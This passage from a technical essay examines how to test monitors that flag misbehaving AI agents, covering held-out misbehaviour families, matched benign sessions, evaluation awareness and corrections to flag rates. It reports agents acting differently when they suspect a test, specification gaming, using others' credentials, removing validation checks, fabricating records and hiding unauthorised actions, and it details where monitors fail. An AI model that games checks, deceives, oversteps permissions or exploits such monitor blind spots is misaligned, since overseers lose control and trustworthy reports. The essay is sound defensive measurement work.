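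However, Advani had no normal trajectories from either outside collection, so we don't know how many of those the detector would have flagged. The false positive rate was about 5% on Advani's own test data, but the detector had learned what is normal from only two sources and might flag trajectories from a third even when nothing was wrong. If it flagged 80% of the benign trajectories from RAS-Eval, its 86% recall on the bad ones would be weak evidence that it can detect misbehaviour.

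This can happen in practice, as Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoMonitor-Bench*. Their test contains 3,010 samples, mostly answers, code and chains of reasoning, in which every misbehaving response has a benign counterpart for the same task. The misbehaviour falls into three categories:

- Safety and permission violations, such as insecure code.
- Sycophancy and bias, where a hint in the prompt leads the model to a wrong answer.
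- Specification gaming, where the model satisfies the grader without doing what the task intended.

The team fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on different parts of a separate training collection. The version trained on sycophantic answers to questions missed very little misbehaviour in almost every category, but it also flagged between 64% and 93% of the benign responses. Without the benign responses, this would have looked like excellent generalisation.

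Training the model on insecure code raised its recall on such code from 41% to 100%, with false alarms on only 3% of the benign code. But its recall on specification gaming in coding tasks was 14%, which a test on insecure code alone would not have revealed.

A larger and more varied training set didn't solve the problem. After training on all 153,581 samples, the model caught 30% of the specification gaming, which Yang and colleagues treat as unseen, down from 51% before training. The trained model did much better than the untrained one on familiar misbehaviour, so the ranking again failed to carry over to unfamiliar misbehaviour.

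Yang and colleagues found the same pattern in a model twice the size. A large general-purpose model with a well-chosen prompt may be less affected, because it hasn't been fitted to one kind of example, and the results of Storf and colleagues give some support to this. But good average recall on a second dataset doesn't show that a particular figure, such as 90%, will hold in real use.

Recall measured on short planted sessions may also overstate recall on longer real ones, even when the misbehaviour is the same. Trajectory Guard's F1 was 0.96 on trajectories of two to five steps but 0.87 on those with eleven or more, and agents in ordinary use often take far more than eleven steps.

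### Misbehaviour that nobody foresaw

Storf and colleagues found transfer to new settings, but they didn't test the monitors on unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour. They checked by hand that every side task in the test fitted the definition of scheming they had used to generate the synthetic sessions.

*Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds randomly generated points to the known anomalies in a detector's training data. This is meant to teach the detector to treat any region without normal data as suspicious, so that it can catch unfamiliar anomalies there. The paper tests the method on network traffic, two sets of medical records, photographs of manufactured goods and harmful text, mostly using types of anomaly that were kept out of the training data.

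Without the random points, a classifier that had learned to separate normal network traffic from one known type of attack could do worse than guessing on types it had not seen. On unseen denial-of-service attacks, its area under the precision–recall curve was 0.345, compared with 0.431 for a random ranking. The random points raised the classifier's score to 0.793 on these attacks, and from 0.180 to 0.649 on probing attacks. Across all five datasets, they improved detection for 19 of the 24 unknown types.

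This is a success for synthetic anomalies, but it doesn't make the validation scores trustworthy. The detectors always scored highly, and usually perfectly, in validation, which used normal data together with known and synthetic anomalies. They could still do badly on unknown anomalies, especially harmful text. A builder who saw only the validation scores could not have predicted which unknown types a detector would miss.

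This method may also work less well on agents. Random points help when misbehaviour occurs where there are no normal data, but when agents misuse permitted tools, their actions often fall among the normal data.

*MAADBench* shows roughly how much it helps to have examples of the right kind. In this benchmark, teams of agents work through escape rooms built from small tasks with known answers, so a program can label each action as right or wrong. The errors occur naturally, but they are mistakes rather than misbehaviour, since the agents are trying to solve the puzzles.

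The benchmark's makers tested 25 detection methods on 17,180 actions, about 20% of them wrong.

| What the detector had to learn from | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| No labels | about 0.60 |
| Normal actions only | 0.70 |
| A small share (5%) of labelled anomalies | 0.80 |
| Full labels | 0.88 |

Even the fully labelled result is probably optimistic for a company that expects new kinds of error, because the training and test actions came from the same agents and the same kind of rooms. A builder with planted examples would probably get a result between the second row and the last, depending on how closely those examples resemble real errors. The benchmark did not measure that resemblance.

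The errors also varied greatly with the model behind the agents. DeepSeek-R1 always chose a correct puzzle to work on next, but got only 46% of its clue observations right. GPT-5.4 got 98% of its observations right, but chose a correct puzzle only 66% of the time. The AUC of one detector, a language model given a few labelled examples, differed by nearly 0.38 between the easiest and hardest of the five underlying models. Switching a company's agents to a new model could therefore change its ensemble's recall, even if the ensemble stayed the same.

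Every type of detector performed close to chance on some errors. The average AUC was 0.51 for wrong choices of the next puzzle, which depend on planning several moves ahead. A tester who planted only wrong tool calls and misread clues would not have discovered this.

### Agents that recognise a test

Testers often produce planted misbehaviour by instructing or tempting a live agent to misbehave. The agent may realise that the situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and act differently.

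In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI notes that models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to test them. An environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next, so planted scenarios can go out of date even if the misbehaviour in them is still relevant.

It is hard to predict whether an agent will behave better or worse in a test than in real work. OpenAI found that models respect warnings at different rates in tests and in production, and its experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what a model thinks the test is for. An agent may push past a warning it would obey in real work if it believes the tester wants to see it overcome obstacles, but it may be more careful than usual if it thinks the test is about obedience.

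An agent that recognises a planted scenario can distort the measured recall. If it treats the scenario as a game, it has little reason to hide what it does, so its misbehaviour may be easier to catch than real misbehaviour, which would make the measured recall too high. The measured recall would be too low if the agent suspects a trap and hides its actions more carefully, as it might.

Clean test runs can also mislead. If agents behave unusually well when they think they are being watched, a threshold set on those runs will flag too many benign sessions in ordinary work. Suppose the ensemble flags 0.1% of clean test sessions but 0.5% of benign sessions in real use. With 90% recall and one bad session in 1,000, the precision estimated from the test runs would be 47%, but the precision in real use would be 15%.

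The problem is worse when the bad sessions come from tests and the benign ones from production. Agents sometimes remark in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and a detector that reads the reasoning could learn to flag those remarks and score well without detecting any misbehaviour. To prevent this, a tester should collect benign sessions from the same test environments, with the same tools and obstacles.

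OpenAI reduces artificial cues by starting from real, de-identified conversations and having different models continue them. For tasks that need tools, another model simulates the tool responses from recorded calls and a snapshot of the code. An inconsistency in a simulated response can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested. Editing stored trajectories, as TrajBench does, avoids this problem when the misbehaviour is planted, because no agent is acting then, but the editing leaves its own traces.

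### Holding out whole families of misbehaviour

A better test would keep entire families of misbehaviour away from the builders. A family is a group of cases that share a basic form, such as leaking data, exceeding permissions, falsely reporting progress or sabotaging code. Splitting individual cases at random is not enough, because near-copies of the same case will end up on both sides. The test could work like this:

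1. Somebody other than the builders sorts the known misbehaviour into families and withholds several of them. The builders may not use these to train detectors, write prompts or choose which detectors to keep.
2. The builders set the threshold on ordinary benign sessions, at a false positive rate their analysts can handle, and record it before they see any results.
3. The tester runs the finished ensemble once on every family, together with benign sessions from the same sources.
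4. The tester adds real incidents that nobody used to improve the ensemble. This excludes OpenAI's replay of the Hugging Face breach.
5. The report gives recall for each family separately, with its margin of error and the false positive rate on the matching benign sessions.

Suppose the results are as follows.

| Family | Used in building? | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks | Yes | 276 of 300 | 92% |
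| Permission breaches | Yes | 264 of 300 | 88% |
| False progress reports | No | 90 of 200 | 45% |
| Sabotaged code | No | 24 of 200 | 12% |
| Real incidents of various kinds | No | 9 of 20 | 45% |

Recall across all cases pooled is 65%, which is not close to the result for any one family. The separate figures show that the company can rely on the ensemble for leaks and permission breaches of the kinds it planted, but needs another safeguard against sabotaged code. With only 20 real incidents, the uncertainty range for recall on them is wide, from 23% to 68%, but even the top of that range is well below the 88% and 92% on familiar planted cases.

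If there are few families of misbehaviour, the builders can withhold each one in turn and rebuild the ensemble each time. This makes better use of the data, but it takes more work and works only if they start from scratch. A language-model reviewer is a particular problem because its training data may include descriptions of any publicly known kind of misbehaviour, even one the builders left out of its prompt.

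For claims about unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour, the sample size is the number of families tested, however many sessions each contains. Suppose an ensemble catches at least half the cases in each of eight withheld families. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, at 95% confidence, the share of all families on which it does this well could be as low as 0.05^(1/8), or 69%. Showing that the share is at least 95% would take 59 families with no failures. Both calculations treat the withheld families as a random sample of those that will occur. That assumption is optimistic, because the withheld families include only kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of.

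OpenAI's auditing agents, which vary tasks and environments to find new ways a model might misbehave, could partly solve that last problem. So far they have found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacement records without telling the user. If an independent team ran such a search after the ensemble was finished, it could find families of misbehaviour that the builders had never considered. These cases would still be elicited, so the same doubts about evaluation awareness would apply, and they could supplement real incidents but not replace them.

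## Does the ensemble detect wrongdoing or only unusual work?

Withholding families of misbehaviour can show whether an ensemble recognises new kinds of bad session, but not whether it can tell a bad session from legitimate work that looks the same. An ensemble can do well on planted cases and on clean records without being able to make that distinction.

Suppose the accounts department adds a detector that flags every session in which the agent emails a file outside the company. A tester plants 50 leaks, and the detector flags them all. It also flags 10 of 1,000 ordinary sessions, because few of those involve outside email, so it has 100% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The tester then tries 50 sessions in which an employee asked the agent to send files to the company's auditors, and the detector flags all of those too.

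Both earlier figures were correct, but the low false positive rate only reflected how rarely the company sends files outside. Anyone can see this by reading the single rule. An ensemble of statistical models and a language-model reviewer could flag the same sessions and get the same scores, but the reason would be much harder to see.

Security researchers have long known about this problem. *Mind the Gap* (2020) summarises a critique of network intrusion detection by Sommer and Paxson, who described a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what they mean to the people running the network. *Should I Raise The Red Flag?* (2019), a survey of anomaly scoring, warns that a system can find anomalies accurately and still be unreliable at finding malicious activity.

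Agent detectors have the same difficulty. *DriftNet* (2026) describes a detector, trained to recognise hijacked agents, that raised 14 false alarms in testing. Some were for routine security patches, clean-up commands and log inspections, which resemble what an intruder does after breaking in. The detector gave 12 of the 14 sessions a probability of attack above 0.99, so a higher threshold would hardly have helped. Most of Snowflake's false alarms also came from such legitimate work. The dependence calculation showed that detectors can agree even when they measure only how unusual the work is.

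### The matched-benign test

A tester can measure how well the ensemble distinguishes wrongdoing from unusual work by pairing each harmful session with a legitimate one that resembles it in task, tools and permissions. The ensemble's separation is its flag rate on the harmful sessions minus its flag rate on the legitimate ones. The detector of outside emails flags 100% of both, so its separation is zero. Tests of whether chatbots refuse too many requests already use similar pairs, and *Membrane* (2026) calls this the established method for such tests.

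To build a pair, the tester can start with the harmful session and write down the one fact that makes it wrong. In the invoice session, that fact might be the employee never agreeing to share the invoices with the accountant. In the benign version the employee agrees, and the agent still emails the same 400 invoices to the same person. The agreement has to appear somewhere the ensemble can read it, such as the request or a list of approved recipients, because otherwise the two records are identical. Pinjari and Saint-Germain similarly supply the user's employer and contacts with every AgentDrift session, because a detector needs them to judge whether a recipient is legitimate.

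In *Influence Is Not Authority*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built 24 cases by changing one fact at a time. In their main example, a user asks an agent to transfer money to Alice. In one version, the user supplies Alice's account number. In another, the agent looks it up with a legitimate banking tool. In a third, the money goes to Mallory, whom the user never mentioned.

They tested a score that estimates how far outside text, rather than the user's request, influenced the action. The score rated the transfer as more suspicious in all 24 cases when the number came from the tool, although the transfer itself was the same. On average, this harmless change moved the score about twice as far as the switch to an unauthorised action. The score did rate unauthorised actions as more suspicious overall, but with the threshold set to flag no authorised actions, it caught only 25% or 37.5%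 of the unauthorised ones, depending on which language model calculated it.

Another way to build pairs is to have an agent do the same task honestly. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) has 108 pairs that share a task, a starting environment and opening steps, then diverge at a marked point. In *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench*, Kucukkurt and Elasky matched 550 honest sessions to 550 from a public collection of attacks by coding agents. Claude Opus 4.5 produced both sets, on the same 116 tasks in the same proportions.

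They then looked for superficial differences that could reveal which sessions were attacks. Every honest session ended with a command that submitted the work, but only 78% of the attacks did, so they deleted that step everywhere. One input was always named "command" in the honest sessions and "cmd" in the attacks. A detector could have scored perfectly by looking for that one word, so they changed the honest sessions to use "cmd" too. The attacks still have slightly more steps, and the honest sessions still contain more text.

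They also had a language model screen the honest sessions, and replaced 12 that it flagged as suspicious. In nine of these, the agent had read a sensitive database key and used it unnecessarily, and in the other three it had installed software from unauthorised addresses. Removing these sessions makes sense if they were misbehaviour, but it also makes the test easier. A screening model may reject the suspicious-looking legitimate sessions that a matched test needs most, as happened with AgentDrift, so a person should read whatever it rejects.

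| Monitor | Attacks flagged | Honest sessions flagged | Separation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 45.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 7.1 |

Someone who tested only on attacks would have picked GPT-5.6 Luna, which flags nearly a third of the honest sessions. Kimi K3 is clearly better on this test, and would be even if it had flagged all 12 replaced sessions, which would have raised its false positive rate to about 4.6%. However, the attacking agents had a second, secret task, so a monitor could do well here by noticing any work that nobody had requested. A builder should use both this test and a harder one made of pairs like those of Ahad and colleagues, in which the agent takes the same kind of action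 with and without permission.

The benign test sessions also need variety. AgentWatcher, a language-model monitor that Ahad and colleagues tested, flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and 4 of 24 authorised ones when the outside text agreed with the user. When the outside text conflicted with the user's request, it flagged all 48 actions, including those where the agent did what the user had asked. Pinjari and Saint-Germain recommend reporting separate false positive rates for ordinary sessions, legitimate sessions that look suspicious, and attacks that the agent refused, because detectors fail on them for different reasons.

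### Counting pairs

Analysing the results pair by pair can make the comparison more precise. Suppose an ensemble flags both sessions in 40 of 100 pairs, only the harmful one in 15, only the benign one in 5, and neither in 40. The separation is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1.5 to 18.5. Treating the 200 sessions as unrelated would widen the interval to about −4 to 24, and the tester could not tell whether the ensemble distinguishes harmful sessions from benign ones at all.

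Repeated runs of the same case can instead make the interval too narrow if they are treated as independent. Ahad and colleagues ran a guardrail called AttriGuard 240 times on authorised actions and 240 times on unauthorised ones. It blocked 47.1% of the authorised actions and 36.3% of the unauthorised ones, a separation of −10.8 points. If the runs had been independent, the interval for this separation would have excluded zero, suggesting that AttriGuard blocks authorised actions more often. But the runs came from only 24 cases. The correct interval is −36.3 to +14.6 points, so the results don't show which kind of action AttriGuard blocks more often.

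A guardrail with poor separation can still prevent harm. In live runs on 14 other tasks, where outside text conflicted with the user's request, switching AttriGuard on cut the share of runs with the unauthorised outcome from 24.3% to 2.9%. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised action, the agent usually went back and did what the user had authorised.

### A monitor that blocked half of both groups

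In August 2026, a developer with an agent-monitoring business published a matched test of his own rule-based monitor, using 44 harmful and 43 benign sessions from SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of agent runs. He says readers should discount his report because of his commercial interest, although most of the results are bad for his product.

His broadest rules reacted to single actions that both attackers and system administrators take, such as running a command with administrator rights. The table gives results before and after he demoted those rules so they no longer caused a block. The counts in the last two rows are calculated from his percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the sessions were independent, because the report doesn't give results for each pair.

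| What he counted | Harmful sessions | Matched benign sessions | Separation (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator-rights rule fired | 33 of 44 (75.0%) | 33 of 43 (76.7%) | −1.7 | −19 to +16 |
| Whole monitor blocked the session | 22 of 44 (50.0%) | 21 of 43 (48.8%) | +1.2 | −19 to +21 |
| Monitor blocked it without the broad rules | 4 of 44 (9.1%) | 2 of 43 (4.7%) | +4.4 | −8 to +17 |

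The rule fired in more sessions than the monitor blocked, so a single firing evidently didn't always lead to a block. The data are consistent with the developer's comparison of the original monitor to a coin toss, but also with a modest true separation of up to about 21 points. The sample is large enough to rule out a separation close to Kimi K3's 83 points on these sessions.

Demoting the broad rules cut the number of legitimate sessions blocked from 21 to 2, but raised the number of harmful sessions missed from 22 to 40. The monitor lost 18 correct blocks and 19 incorrect ones, which supports the developer's conclusion that the broad rules had been detecting ordinary administration. The separation rose from 1.2 to 4.4 points, but this change is far too small to be meaningful with so few sessions. If the true separation were 4.4 points, the developer would need about 500 harmful and 500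 legitimate sessions for an 80% chance of confirming it.

The effect on precision is equally uncertain. If 8.2% of sessions were harmful, as in AISI's July test, and all the benign ones resembled these, 8.4% of the original monitor's blocks would be correct, about the same as if it blocked sessions at random. Without the broad rules, about 15% of blocks would be correct, but this estimate rests on six blocked sessions.

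The developer also looked for a measurement that would separate harmful sessions from benign ones after his rule had fired. He tried fourteen measurements of the agents' behaviour on 40 such sessions, but two could not apply to this collection. The best of the other twelve had an AUC of 0.570. The best of twelve useless measurements would usually score at least that well by chance. His result is strong evidence against these rules and measurements, but it doesn't show that behaviour can never reveal wrongdoing, since several language models did much better on Kucukkurt and Elasky's sessions. SLEIGHT-Bench also contains no network activity, so he couldn't test whether outgoing connections would have helped.

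His earlier results show how easily a tester can miss the problem. In *Trying to measure whether agent monitors actually catch problems during the run*, a July post rejected by moderators of the forum LessWrong, he reported that his structural rules had caught 90.4% of 2,924 attack sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 50.0% because the attacks were different. The test also had no benign sessions, so it couldn't have shown whether the rules distinguish attacks from benign work.

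Another test in the same post had 453 harmful sessions and 60 benign ones. With a narrow list of permitted tools, the monitor had a recall of 97.7% and an F1 of 0.843, but it flagged every benign session. With a broader list, it flagged only one benign session, but its recall fell to 10.5%.

### Fewer false alarms and worse detection

In a more extreme example from the August report, the developer gave the monitor an honest declaration of the tools each agent was allowed to use. The false positive rate on benign sessions fell from 0.417 to zero, but the share of harmful cases that the monitor missed rose from 0.259 to 1.000. It had caught 40 of the 54 harmful cases before the change and caught none afterwards.

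A builder who tested only on a clean corpus would have recorded this as a great improvement. Even the zero false-alarm rate is weak evidence, because a rate of 0.417 could come from as few as 12 benign sessions (5 of 12), and no false alarms in 12 sessions would be compatible with a true rate of up to 22%. The 54 misses are more informative, because they imply that recall on cases like these is at most about 5%.

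Declaring an agent's permissions may still be worthwhile, because a company can enforce them to limit the damage the agent could do. The developer recommends treating this as a separate requirement from detection, with its own test. Otherwise a vendor could meet a false-alarm target with a product that detects nothing.

The usual trade-off is less drastic. *TACT-Bench* (2026) compared two guards on six assistants that handle customers' orders and accounts. Depending on the assistant, the broad guard blocked between 20.7% and 57.5% of the data-changing calls in attacks, but also between 18.4% and 38.3% of those in benign sessions. The narrower guard blocked between 5.0% and 25.0% in attacks and at most 5.9% in benign sessions. The assistants' average success on benign tasks rose slightly with the narrower guard, but it let most of the harmful calls through. The choice between the guards therefore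 depends on how much harm a missed attack would do.

### A correct program that could never fire

The same developer built an accumulator to catch agents that spread risky actions over several sessions. It keeps a running risk total for each agent, carries part of it into the next session and reduces it over time. It passed all 24 of its unit tests, which automatically check that small pieces of code give the right output.

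The program capped the total at 0.20 and carried half of it forward, so a session could inherit at most 0.10. An alarm required at least 0.12, so the inherited total could never have raised one by itself. All 24 tests were correct, but they checked the arithmetic and not whether the inherited total could reach the alarm threshold.

One planted series of sessions that should trigger an alarm would have exposed this fault immediately, while clean records wouldn't have exposed it at all. Builders should run at least one such case for every detector, through the complete system and with the settings they will use in practice.

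The accumulator's code had been correct from the start, and it could fire once the developer corrected the cap, but it was still not good at recognising misbehaviour. It multiplied the monitor's false positives by between 2.16 and 5.42, and he judged it unusable.

### Testing on self-written cases

The developer also recreated ten agent sessions from published accounts of incidents and ran his detectors on them. This test was circular because he had written both the sessions and the detectors from the same accounts. His recreations were likely to include the features he had noticed in the incidents and built the detectors to find.

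In the developer's version of the Hugging Face breach, the monitor contained 13 of 16 steps. Those steps were only the decisions that the published account described, and the real breach involved about 17,600 actions. The developer warns against reading the result as 81% of the breach contained.

Failures in a circular test are more informative than successes, because the test favours the developer. The developer expected his detectors to catch an incident in which an agent scanned about 9,000 targets, but none did. One detector flagged sessions that used a file they had just written. It worked as intended on the Hugging Face case, but it also stopped every benign data-processing agent he tried, because such agents routinely save data and read it back to check it.

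To get a fair test, he published a detector on August 1, before the transcript he wanted to test it on was public, along with its threshold, scoring rule and four predictions. The detector looks for an agent that recognises in its written reasoning that its target may be real and that the action would be wrong, but carries on. He included a hash, which is a short code calculated from the file, and this code would change if he altered the detector. He also promised to publish the result whatever it was, and not to repair the detector and try again.

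The next day he noticed that he had settled the detector and the scoring but not how he would divide the transcript into pieces for the detector to read. The number of pieces affected one of the predictions, so he published the method for dividing the transcript too. On August 5 he registered the same detector for a second test, on transcripts that AISI had promised to release. He marked this registration as contaminated because he had already read AISI's description of the agents' reasoning. Neither test had a result when he wrote his report.

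Advance registration stops a builder from adjusting a detector after seeing the answers, but it doesn't ensure that the test cases are suitable. If the test includes only harmful transcripts, a detector could succeed by flagging everything. The registration should also name the matched benign sessions, or the rule for choosing them, and state how well the detector must separate them from the harmful ones to succeed.

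### When unusual work deserves a review

Defenders of anomaly detection can reply that an innocent session may still be worth checking. AISI found its July incident through an alert about unusual data transfers. The detector of outside emails would also save reviewers a lot of time, even though its separation is zero. Suppose 100 of 100,000 sessions are leaks and 1% of the rest involve legitimate outside email. The detector would flag about 1,100 sessions, about 9% of them leaks, compared with 0.1% of all sessions.

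This is a good argument for sending unusual sessions to a reviewer, but a much weaker one for stopping them automatically. The developer's monitor stopped nearly half of the legitimate sessions in his test. Reviewing a legitimate email takes a few minutes, while stopping an agent before it finishes an urgent repair may cause serious trouble.

If the ensemble doesn't measurably separate wrongdoing from unusual work, its builder should call it a monitor of unusual or sensitive activity. An alert should then read "The agent sent 400 invoices to a new outside address" rather than "data theft detected", because the ensemble can't support an accusation of theft. The builder should also compare the ensemble with a simpler method, such as listing the sessions with the most outside email. If reviewers check 500 sessions from each and find 30 problems with the ensemble and 28 with the list, the ensemble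 is probably not worth using.

An ensemble may detect misbehaviour in some families and only the underlying activity in others. If it flags 85% of falsified progress reports and 5% of matched honest ones, the builder can reasonably say that it detects falsified reports. If it flags 90% of leaks but also 88% of authorised transfers, the builder can only say that it detects transfers.

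## Can flag rates support a verdict on an agent?

Even an ensemble that detects misbehaviour evaluates one session at a time, while a company often wants a verdict on the agent, such as whether it is safe to deploy or misbehaves more than another agent. Suppose the accounts department tries two agents on 100,000 sessions each, and the ensemble flags 2.0% of agent A's sessions and 1.2% of agent B's. The difference is far too large to be chance, but whether A misbehaves more often depends on how many of the flags are false alarms.

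### Correcting the flag rate

An agent's flags come from the misbehaving sessions that the ensemble catches and the benign ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

The true rate is the base rate of misbehaviour for that one agent. Solving for it gives

true rate = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way for language models used as judges. The table applies it to the two agents, whose flag rates are the same in every row.

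| False positive rate | Recall | A's true rate | B's true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% for both | 60% for both | 1.7% | 0.34% |
| 1.9% for A, 0.9% for B | 60% for both | 0.17% | 0.51% |
| 1.0% for both | 60% for A, 30% for B | 1.7% | 0.69% |
| 1.0% for both | 60% for A, 10% for B | 1.7% | 2.2% |

In the first row, A misbehaves five times as often as B. In the second, B misbehaves three times as often as A, although A's false positive rate has changed by only 0.9 points and B's by 0.1. If both agents have the same recall, the order reverses once A's false positive rate exceeds B's by about 0.8 points, which is the gap between their flag rates. Recall matters less in this example, because B's recall has to fall to nearly a tenth before B looks worse.

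Measuring false positive rates this precisely takes a lot of data. With 1,000 benign sessions per agent and a rate of about 1%, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates is about 0.9 points, so the department couldn't say which agent was worse. With 10,000 per agent, the margin is about 0.3 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes this uncertainty in its confidence intervals and proposes a way to divide labelling between benign and misbehaving sessions to narrow them. For agent A in the first row, the best ratio would be about twelve benign sessions to each misbehaving one.

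The correction can also give impossible answers. If the department estimated B's false positive rate at 1.3%, the correction would put B's true rate at −0.17%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checks whether items recommended by language models exist in a catalogue. It reports negative rates in three of four cases on one dataset, where one of the judge's error rates was estimated from three labels.

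Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when using GPT-5.4 to judge whether different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar comments. The model wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a false positive rate of about 3.2%, and the study set an estimate to zero whenever the model matched a smaller share of pairs than this. With only 94 pairs, the real false positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 9%. The study handles this uncertainty well by recalculating its estimates 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates. In a report on an agent, a zero given without its uncertainty would be misleading, because readers could think the agent never misbehaves.

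The estimate is also unstable when recall is close to the false positive rate, because the correction divides by the difference between them. The rule-based monitor in the previous section blocked 50.0% of harmful sessions and 48.8% of matched benign ones. The difference is 1.2 points, so a one-point change in the monitor's flag rate would move the estimated true rate by 83 points.

### Why error rates differ between agents

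Builders often measure an ensemble's error rates once and apply them to every agent. This is valid only if the judge makes errors at the same rates whichever model it is judging, a condition that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls "judge invariance". There are several reasons to doubt that this condition holds for agents.

Session length alone can produce the reversal in the table. Suppose each step of a benign session has a 0.05% chance of setting off a false alarm, independently of the others. An agent that takes 38 steps per session will have a false positive rate of 1.9%, and one that takes 18 steps will have a rate of 0.9%. If A checks its work more often or splits each task into smaller calls, the extra steps will raise its false positive rate.

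Tasks and tools matter for the same reason. If A handles disputes and audits while B handles routine invoices, A will read more records and email more outsiders, so the volume check and the data-flow rule will flag it more often. A new model version can also raise the false positive rate without misbehaving any more than the old one. The rarity score was fitted to the old version's sessions, so a harmless change in the order of calls will score as unusual until someone refits the detector.

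Recall can differ between agents A and B even if the ensemble treats their sessions identically. Suppose it catches 90% of data leaks and 30% of false progress reports. If A's misbehaviour is split equally between the two, recall on A is 60%. If B's is one-tenth leaks and nine-tenths false reports, recall on B is 36%. Recall will also be lower for an agent that reveals less in its written reasoning.

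Testing both agents on the same tasks removes one of these differences. One way to do this is OpenAI's method of having different models continue the same real conversations. The sessions could still differ in length and in the kinds of misbehaviour they contain, so the tester would still have to check the error rates separately for each agent.

*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* checked whether its judge was lenient towards the one model, of the four it assessed, that came from the judge's own vendor. The judge's net bias was −0.041 on that model's items and −0.039 on the others', so there was no sign of favouritism. The check is incomplete, though, because false positives and false negatives cancel out in net bias. The judge's overall bias of −0.040 came from 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, but a different mix of errors could have given the same figure.

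### Reading the flags from each agent

The accounts department could probably settle the matter with the least effort by reading some of the flagged sessions to estimate precision. Multiplying the flag rate by precision gives the share of all sessions that are both flagged and bad, and dividing that by recall gives the true rate of bad sessions. This calculation doesn't require the false positive rate.

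If reviewers read 100 flagged sessions from each agent, they would confirm about 51 of A's and 17 of B's in the first row of the table, and about 5 of A's and 25 of B's in the second. These results differ enough that reviewers could tell the two situations apart from the 200 sessions, which would take about 67 hours to read at 20 minutes each.

Reviewers shouldn't know which agent produced a session, since they may already have an opinion about the agents. They should also judge the session before seeing the ensemble's score. In the recommender study, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges could sway people towards agreeing with it.

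Evaluators can instead label a random sample of each agent's sessions and use the flags only to refine the result. PPI++, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers, starts with the share of bad sessions in the labelled sample. It subtracts the sample's flag rate from the flag rate in the full traffic, multiplies the difference by a weight chosen to reduce the variance, and adds the result to that share. This works without judge invariance or known recall because every agent gets its own labels. The drawback is that when misbehaviour is rare, people must read many sessions to find a few bad ones. A thousand random sessions from each agent would take about 670 hours to read, and in the first row of the table they would contain about 17 bad sessions from A and three from B.

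### Validity as an argument about use

Even a correct estimate of the true rate may not answer the company's question. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for tests of qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety. A test has construct validity if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) observes that the idea has received little attention in AI evaluation.

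Michael Kane, who studied educational testing, later developed a view of validation as an argument. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that, on this view, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score and not to the test itself. The evaluator first sets out the steps that lead from the score to the conclusion or decision, then gives evidence for each. A flag rate could therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, so the claim that an ensemble "has been validated" is incomplete unless it states the purpose.

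For a decision about an agent, the steps might be:

1. The monitoring covered all the sessions it was supposed to cover.
2. The flags, after correction, give the rate of misbehaviour in those sessions.
3. The agent will behave similarly in the work it is about to do.
4. Misbehaviour at that rate is acceptable, given the harm it would cause and the alternatives.

Kane's principle is that strong evidence for one step can't make up for weak evidence for another. The company could measure recall on 10,000 planted cases without learning whether its monitoring records were complete.

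The steps of an argument can also fail to connect even when each has good evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that different people often produce evidence about an AI system in separate studies, which someone later combines into an argument. The paper proposes recording what each study covers and comparing the records field by field. For the accounts agents, the fields would include the model version, the tasks, the tools, the ensemble's threshold and the definition of misbehaviour. If the company measured recall on last year's model, false positives on routine invoices, and the flag rate on a new model handling disputes, it couldn't validly combine the three numbers in the correction.

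### Three uses of the same flags

Choosing sessions for review requires the least evidence. The company only has to show that the ensemble does this better than a simpler method. Different error rates for A and B do little harm, because a person reads each flagged session before anyone draws a conclusion about the agent. The company doesn't need to know the ensemble's recall either, as long as nobody treats the unflagged sessions as clean.

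Comparing two agents requires enough independent sessions, plus either evidence about both agents' error rates or reviewed flags and a rough estimate of recall. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) describes a study in which Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorised actions in 19 of 20 runs of one simulated research task, and hid 11 of them. The researchers warned that 20 runs per model, in scenarios selected to find failures, don't support a general ranking of safety. An agent that didn't misbehave in 20 runs could still misbehave in up to 14% of runs. More runs would narrow that range but wouldn't make the scenarios more representative.

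Comparing agents also requires an agreed measure of harm. Suppose A misbehaves in 17 of every 1,000 sessions, at an average cost of $50 per affected session, and B in 3.4 of every 1,000, at an average cost of $1,000. A misbehaves five times as often, but B costs $3,400 per 1,000 sessions and A only $850. A company that wants the agent that does less damage would wrongly choose B if it compared only the rates.

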